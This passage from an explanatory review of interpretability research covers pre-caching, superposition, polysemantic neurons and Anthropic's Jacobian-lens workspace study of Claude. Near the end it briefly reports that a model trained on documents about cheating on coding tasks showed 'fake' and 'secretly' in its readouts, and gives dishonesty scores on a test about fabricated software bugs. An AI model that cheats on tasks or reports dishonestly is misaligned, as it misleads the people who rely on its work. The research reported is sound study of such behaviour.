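For Othello, they trained a six-layer transformer on random games and fitted linear probes for the board. In every layer, the probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap widened in the deeper layers. The influence totals had these 95% confidence intervals, in arbitrary units:

| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
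| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. The network therefore learns these squares too, but less well. This helps explain why the networks Vafa and colleagues tested tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

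Circuit sharing appears to be the larger of the two contributions to the model's tracking of useless squares. The same disc will affect the legal moves at other points in the game, and the weights trained to track it at those points also operate when it doesn't matter.

The interval for the direct contribution to useless squares is wide and reaches almost as high as the interval for the pre-cached contribution, so the two contributions could be of similar size. The figures also come from a single network and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move, and they varied considerably over the course of the game. A separate comparison supports the role of pre-caching. A myopic Othello network trained less stably, predicted worse and represented the board much less clearly.

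### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 and 27 equally likely tokens, respectively.

Probes for simple syntax, however, such as parts of speech and grammatical roles like subject or object, did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In every layer of the ordinary models, direct learning influenced these features significantly more than pre-caching did. This makes sense, because the grammar of the current word helps predict the next one.

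The third kind of feature was a token's position in the original story. The models received 64-token passages from random points in the stories, so they had to infer this position from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching influenced this feature more than direct learning did, and began contributing partway through training. This is one less local feature that relies on pre-caching, but it doesn't account for the whole rise in the loss.

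The gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, even though the models were much smaller and Wu and colleagues had found that the gap grows with size. The two studies used different data, training lengths and forms of myopic training. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient just before the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values, so those weights could still learn to help later positions. Rofin and colleagues blocked it just after those weights, so they could learn only from each position's attention to itself. Some of the 0.76 gap may therefore come from less effective attention rather than from a lack of information prepared for later positions.

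### Estimates for Gemma 2

Retraining a large language model twice is too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead estimated the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence from the finished model. They took features found by a sparse autoencoder in layer 15, switched each one off at a token where it was highly active, and measured how the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

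A high Q suggests that a feature mainly serves later positions. The link between Q and influence assumes that the model's predictions match the data perfectly and that the changes are small. It also holds only near the finished model, so Q doesn't reveal which route built the feature during training. *Position* (2026) gives a reason for caution about finished models, since it reports that neurons that respond selectively to one kind of input were a leftover from early training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces circuits in realistic models back to particular training examples.

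Among the 14,565 features with a large enough effect to analyse, those with the highest and lowest Q were mostly about code or formal structure. A feature for class and method definitions in programs had the highest Q, about 13,700. A feature for web code that refers to scripts and style sheets had the lowest, 0.002, and one for the article "An" was also near the bottom, at 0.011. Features about poverty or social events fell in the middle.

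So the ratios for code features are more spread out, but these features aren't consistently pre-cached. One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5.1 for formal features and 3.4 for the others. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal tasks such as parsing code need pre-caching, which could explain the highest ratios. When they artificially strengthened features with a high Q, the model also wrote more code and punctuation. But a ratio becomes very large whenever its denominator is close to zero, and code has many tokens that are nearly certain whatever the feature does. This could produce some of the extreme values even if those features do little for later tokens.

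### Storing, looking ahead and planning

Rofin and colleagues also tested the breadcrumbs hypothesis in Gemma. They trained linear maps on the model's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high Q contributed less than those with a low Q. Information about these later tokens therefore seems to come mainly from features that also help predict the next token, as the hypothesis holds.

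Pre-caching may still be important, because the information a position stores for later need not be a guess about later tokens. In Conditioned Majority, for example, the network stores the fact that the preceding token was an A. The results from Gemma suggest that pre-caching and looking ahead are largely separate.

Planning is an even stricter notion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the text leading up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". This counts as planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is", which the model could easily predict without knowing the capital.

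By contrast, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to select "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Of the Qwen-3 models whose features Hanna and Ameisen examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line toward it.

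Other results on planning ahead vary with the task and the test. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that 23 open models prepare for upcoming rhymes. In ordinary text, the probes in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did not clearly outperform word frequencies at predicting the token eight places ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that transformers trained to find paths computed information about distant tokens, while those trained on artificial grammars mainly prepared for the next few tokens.

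### Competition for the same activations

If one set of activations has to serve both the next prediction and later ones, the two uses may interfere. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by changing the architecture. They split the gradient at each position into one part from its own prediction and another from all later predictions, then assigned the parts to separate positions by inserting an extra position after every token to make the prediction. Later positions can read the extra position for only a short time, while the original remains available.

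This lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, from 3.107 to 3.065 in the smallest (53 million parameters) and from 2.458 to 2.390 in the largest (1.7 billion). But the extra positions also give the model more computation. In a control version with the same additional computation, the extra position both made the prediction and kept the lasting record. Separating the two uses gave a loss only about 0.02 lower than this control at every size. On this evidence, the two uses compete, but their competition raises the loss only slightly, and the increase doesn't grow with scale. It happens to equal the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2 by a different method.

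### From routes to origins

The three routes don't correspond one to one with the four origins. Direct learning, for example, builds features that improve the next prediction, but such a feature may be either required or merely favoured over another that would work as well. The colour of a disc is required when it decides whether a move is legal.

Whether a network needs pre-caching depends on its architecture. When a transformer can fetch information at the point where it needs it, as in the example of the repeated code word, training at most favours storing that information earlier. In Conditioned Majority, a two-layer network seems to have no good alternative to marking tokens in advance, so its later predictions require the marks, even though they don't help it predict at the tokens where it makes them.

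Circuit sharing gives the clearest case of a by-product. A network may compute a feature at a position where it is useless and no later position uses it, because the feature is needed at other positions and the network applies the same weights at all of them. Dropping the feature where it is useless would not make the predictions worse. This may be why the grid-walk transformers represented grid positions differently even when their next-move probabilities were the same, since the attention head that averages the moves works in much the same way throughout the sequence.

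The architecture favours such a feature at that position because it makes computing the feature everywhere easier than computing it only where it helps. Engineers chose to share the weights, but nobody designed the feature. It isn't accidental either, since training from a different random start should produce it again.

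## Features produced by chance, noise and architecture

The strongest candidates for accidental structure are polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

### Superposition

The older explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in a network small enough to analyse fully. The network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter hidden vector, h, and then tries to recover them:

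h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

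A smaller example shows why rarity matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, place three features in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and b is zero, the network recovers the following values:

| Active features | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
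| One | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, arranging the three features in a triangle gives an average error of about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and always guessing the average for the third gives an error of 0.0475. If the features are active half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the alternative's is only 0.25. The two errors are equal when each feature is active a third of the time.

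If the two dimensions are neurons, at least one of them must be polysemantic, meaning it responds to more than one of the three features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that each have their own neuron and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

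Sharing dimensions doesn't always lower the loss, either. In the simpler model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), many features get either a whole dimension or nothing, depending on their importance. Sharing lowers the loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution, meaning that much of their variation comes from rare extremes. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on (or off) less than about 21% of the time.

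The prediction objective can explain why features share dimensions, given the width that the engineers chose, but it may not explain which features share them. For example, there are ten ways to split six equally important, equally rare and independent features in four dimensions into two triangles, all with the same loss. If training produced two triangles, the random starting weights would determine which features ended up together.

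### Collisions with neurons to spare

Superposition depends on a network having too few neurons to give each feature its own. However, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough. They call this *incidental polysemanticity*.

Their toy network resembles the one above, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and only one feature is active at a time. The loss also includes a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Let w be the list of one feature's weights on all the neurons. If we ignore the other features and drop constant factors, a positive weight wₖ changes at the rate

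(1 − |w|²) · wₖ − λ

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from all of them. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.6 on two neurons, and λ is 0.1. The factor in brackets is 1 − 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.15. The larger weight changes by 0.105 − 0.1 = 0.005 and the smaller by 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so one grows as the other shrinks. This continues until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start. Negative weights behave in the same way with the signs reversed.

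If two features, say dogs and aeroplanes, start with their largest weights on the same neuron, both will tend to settle there. Whether both stay depends on the signs of those weights. If both weights are positive, an image of a dog also activates the output for aeroplanes. That raises the loss, so training shrinks the smaller weight until only one feature is left on the neuron. If one weight is positive and the other negative, an image of a dog makes the aeroplane output negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero. The overlap then doesn't raise the loss, so training leaves both features on the neuron.

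Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can lead to incidental polysemanticity too.

### Counting the collisions

With m neurons, the chance that two given features start out on the same one is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 5 pairs should collide. At least 900 neurons have no feature at all, yet the chance of avoiding every collision is only about 0.6%, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. About half of the colliding pairs will have opposite signs, which leaves two or three polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed fairly well with the predicted number of polysemantic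 neurons, which falls from about 64 to about 4 over that range.

Adding neurons reduces collisions slowly. A network with a million features would need about 500 billion neurons to bring the expected number of colliding pairs down to one.

These collisions are fully accidental. Their number is roughly predictable, but which features collide depends only on the random starting weights. The objective doesn't require features to share neurons, because a network with a separate neuron for each feature would predict equally well.

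The result relies on the assumption that two features never occur together. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared in the same image, their opposite contributions to the neuron would cancel and the network would detect neither, so training would tend to separate them. Most unrelated features probably do occur together rarely, but the toy model doesn't show how often they do in a real network. Shi and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in trained models, though the theory covers only simplified ones.

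Other evidence points to the starting weights. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes a network whose neurons began with a negative average bias, which makes them harder to activate. After training, its neurons were about as specialised as those of the best network trained with a penalty on activations, and its loss was lower. The task therefore didn't require the extra mixing of features that appeared with an ordinary start.

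### Did researchers misread the mixing?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most apparent mixing in real networks came from faulty architectures and weak tools. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit in InceptionV1 that researchers first presented as superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

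Retraining provides stronger evidence that architecture can cause neurons to mix features. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but added architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the old network had mixed features only because it had too few neurons, the new one should have mixed them too.

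Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons.

These experiments are evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixed neurons, but they don't measure how much the feature directions overlap. The rotation example shows that neurons can change from mixed to clean while the angles between features stay the same. Features may also overlap outside the neurons. All of a transformer's neurons write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so the directions they write must overlap even if each neuron represents a single feature.

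Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads from one thing to a related one during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think these features were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

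Part of the difference comes from the tools. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". One tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text, and it listed unrelated functions for the neuron instead. The figures also depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function. Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise.

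Counting poles separately can hide incidental polysemanticity. In Lecomte and colleagues' toy model, collisions between features survive only when the features have opposite signs, so a neuron that is positive for dogs and negative for aeroplanes would count as two clean poles. When the model has as many neurons as features, about a quarter of its neurons would have such a pair, and all of them could pass the audit. A better test for chance would check whether the two poles of the same neuron have related functions.

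### What a neuron adds to the model's output

Most earlier studies looked at what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what neurons contribute. A neuron's contribution is simpler than its inputs because the neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

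One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't connect the two topics, which seem unrelated. But the pairing need not be due to chance, because the same word fits both kinds of prompt.

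Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input, since the "John" neuron responds to more than one. A low rate would rule out collisions like those in the toy model only if it also covered concepts that a neuron suppresses. In that model, a neuron shared by dogs and aeroplanes raises the output for one and lowers the output for the other every time it fires.

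A neuron may also seem to combine two concepts when it is really responding to one word form with two meanings, such as "bank", according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026). The ambiguity is then in the language, so there is no need to explain why the network would put two concepts on one neuron.

### How few neurons does a model need?

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

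Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output. They grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell text that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. They still found some neurons that were genuinely polysemantic.

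Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23, measuring how many neurons each model must keep at each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of models without mixture-of-experts layers.

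In the model Goodfire studied, one expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the same tokens. Whether this also happens in Goodfire's model is still unknown.

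The reply bears more on how easily people can understand a whole model than on whether its neurons mix features by chance. A model that needs 286,000 neurons for each token is hard to follow even if each neuron represents a single feature, and a neuron that rarely matters could still combine two unrelated features. A test of Cammarata's 90% estimate is planned but not yet published.

Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), raises the question of how far such results depend on the prompts that researchers examine. A collision is especially easy to miss because it persists when the two features rarely occur together, and one of them may hardly appear in the text studied.

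### Telling chance from other causes

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers train a network again:

| Cause of the mixing | New random start | Twice as many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixing remains, perhaps in new combinations | Less mixing, unless the network learns more features |
| Chance collisions | About as many pairs, but different ones | About half as many pairs |
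| Related features grouped together | Much the same groups | Groups split into finer ones |

The most direct test of chance is to retrain the network from a new random start. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features should share a neuron by chance in each run. A pair from the first run has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron again in the second, so the expected number of pairs common to both runs is about 0.005. If even one pair shared a neuron in both runs, something other than chance would probably be responsible.

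The unusually good grid cells that appeared in only one run of Schaeffer and colleagues' search failed this test, but other features pass it easily. Elhage and colleagues note that curve-detecting neurons appear reliably in capable vision models, although chance may still determine which neuron in a layer detects a given curve.

Changing a network's width gives less clear results, because real data may contain far more useful features than any network can hold. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the hidden dimensions of their toy network in that situation, it learned twice as many features. Mixing that persists in a wider network could therefore still come from superposition. Changing the architecture at a fixed size avoids this problem, so Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 provides evidence about what causes the mixing.

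Retraining a large language model from several random starts is expensive, but copies saved during a single training run can also help distinguish the explanations, because they differ in timing. In a chance collision, the neuron responds at least weakly to both features from the beginning, whereas in recursive generalisation the second feature develops out of the first. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons, their roles had expanded to include related features in a reasonable way. That fits recursive generalisation, though the neurons came from a single architecture and Cammarata picked them by hand.

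## What is found inside large language models

Nobody can write down the full hidden state behind a novel or a web page, so researchers studying models of ordinary text have to choose what to look for. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for places and dates in the language model Llama 2. Using linear probes, they estimated places' latitudes and longitudes from the activations for their names, accurately enough to draw a recognisable world map. They also used probes to estimate dates for historical figures and news headlines.

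Later work makes these maps less remarkable. Karkada and colleagues derived similar ones from how often place names occur together, and even simple word vectors contain them. A model may also answer questions about geography without using the map a probe can read. Two studies from 2026 change the representations they find and check how the output changes.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), a study of its own Claude models that drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, while a small selection of information enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The researchers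 looked for representations in Claude that serve the same functions, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic also invited outside experts to respond, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

The study's main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

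A tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position passes through the later layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and the ones after it. For tiny changes this effect is linear, so a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over the positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens to get one matrix J for each layer. Averaging keeps the model's general tendency to output the word for a concept, whereas the slopes from a single passage would also reflect how the model was using the concept there.

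To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J and then by the model's own output matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the final layer.

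In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. It wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello, explains in the commentary why a model might represent words it isn't about to output. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it immediately looks up "basketball" and "Chicago", which are unlikely to come next but may be useful at later positions. This resembles the pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues measured in small networks. It also fits Anthropic's comparisons, in which versions of the lens that ignored later tokens were only slightly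 better than the logit lens.

The readouts make sense only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. An experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change at the 38% mark, which suggests that the early readouts don't fail only because of a flaw in the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activations shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about the 38% mark they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, had proposed a test of this kind.

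### Swapping concepts

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

For example, suppose the activations consist of three numbers, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), and the direction for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector (3.3, 0.4, 5) then contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant", and an unrelated 5 in the third place. Exchanging the 3 and the 0.5 gives (2.3, 2.4, 5), which leaves the unrelated part unchanged.

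On 50 questions with a hidden step, swapping the hidden concept made the new answer the model's first choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept to find the answer. The timing is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

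A shared workspace should also make one representation available for many purposes. Swapping Claude's representation of "France" for that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't detect.

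The researchers also built representations of concepts without the lens, from average activations. They split each one into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder, then swapped each part separately:

| Task | Share of variance in the lens part | Success with the lens part | Success with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
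| Answer a question with a hidden step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the naming task, success meant that the new item was among the model's top five choices; in the other task, the new answer had to rank first. When the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the naming task and 6% in the other. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers copying the concept back into those directions.

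The naming result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model produces. The questions with a hidden step are better evidence, because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

### What Claude can do without these directions

Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that can be built from a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. So the material that Claude draws on for reports and flexible reasoning, as far as the lens can detect it, makes up at most a tenth of the variance. Concepts without a single-token name may add to that share.

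Much of what Claude does doesn't depend on this material. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this material. Claude then said the language was French, and when it named an author who wrote in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Continuing text with a fixed line width requires tracking the length of the current line. While Claude continued such text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. All three tasks require the count, but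 Claude uses the J-space only to answer the two questions.

The researchers then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Performance barely declined on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical word problems declined much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

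At most positions in ordinary documents, removal changed the next-token prediction much less. The exceptions included positions where the next word depended on an unstated fact, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. If prediction training produced the J-space, it probably did so largely because of positions like these.

### A workspace or a useful vocabulary?

Dehaene and Naccache write that the division between the J-space and everything else appears because it is useful for flexible planning, although training does not explicitly promote it. They suggest that brains and artificial networks may arrive at the same solution when they have to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results.

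Their first point is sound, because the prediction objective doesn't specify a workspace. The removal tests show that the J-space is useful, but they don't show whether good prediction requires a J-space or training merely tends to produce one.

Nanda suggests an untested explanation for why a model's intermediate concepts line up with its vocabulary. Many parts of a model write or read the concept "basketball", and they must use the same direction for it. Any direction would work, but the output matrix already links one to the word. Training updates from many different texts may reinforce that direction, while updates toward other directions cancel out.

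Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, find strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations and weaker evidence that these form a single connected stream. The full theory also requires specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast, and Gurnee and colleagues report no clear evidence of these. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens is built to find directions with large effects, so the finding that these directions have wide influence might reflect how the researchers chose them.

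Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model will name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
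| Facts with a hidden step | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Not replicated |

For the hidden facts, the problem may come from easy pairs such as France and Paris. A model could reach "Paris" by combining general French associations with "capital city", without first identifying France. Nanda thinks the timing of the swaps makes this unlikely in Claude. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model.

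Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but doubts that all the finer details will hold in other models. Nanda also expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce false positives, and declines to judge the analogy with a global workspace.

### Before and after post-training

Claude has had a lot of training beyond prediction, so its J-space might come from that later stage. Gurnee and colleagues therefore applied the lens to both a post-trained model and its base model. They conclude that the workspace already exists in the base model, so prediction training is enough to produce it. The base model has no default point of view, but post-training adds the point of view of the Assistant, the character Claude plays in conversation.

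In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says that the pain has gone. The post-trained model's readout in the middle of this message depended on the dose. It was "safe" for 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for 8,000. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. When users mentioned a bereavement, both models represented words of sympathy while writing the reply, so the base model had already learned from prediction what a sympathetic assistant would say. Post-training made the model more likely to represent these words earlier, while it was still reading the message.

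Gurnee and colleagues had reason to expect this, because a post-trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word and can instead use the positions in the user's message to prepare its reply. Even if post-training scores only the Assistant's words, it can still shape what the model computes at those positions through pre-caching.

In another test, both models were told to copy a sentence while not thinking about an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, and in both the forbidden concept appeared in the lens on nearly every trial. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model. "Damn" appeared in 82% and 30%, respectively. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept.

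The post-trained model may be noticing its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. Suppression almost never worked with these prompts, so there were hardly any successes to compare, and the words might be a response to the instruction itself. These comparisons between the two models also rely on readouts, which can't show whether the base model uses its J-space in the same way.

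Further training on documents can change what the J-space contains. One model was trained on invented documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks. Even before any reinforcement learning, "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests.

The researchers also put concepts into the J-space on purpose. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to produce reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. Only the words of the reflection counted towards the loss. Afterwards, "honestly" and "ethical" appeared in the lens during similar tasks, even when nobody asked the model to reflect. The model's dishonesty score on a test about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but left the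 original model's score unchanged. On a second test, the removal undid only part of the improvement. In this case the researchers designed the contents of the J-space, but the model already had a J-space before this training.

### Words and their roles

A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts are related. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested a specific hypothesis about how networks combine concepts.

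Adding up word vectors loses the order of the words. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. A *tensor product representation* pairs each word, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and adds up the resulting grids. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, "cats chase dogs" becomes the following, leaving out the verb:

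| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 3 |
| Second number | 2 | 1 |

"Dogs chase cats" exchanges the two columns. A linear map then turns the grid into an ordinary vector:

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler, each r is its role, and W and b are the same for every input. Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the new study, introduced this format in 1987 for designing networks that handle symbols. The new study tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it without being designed to.

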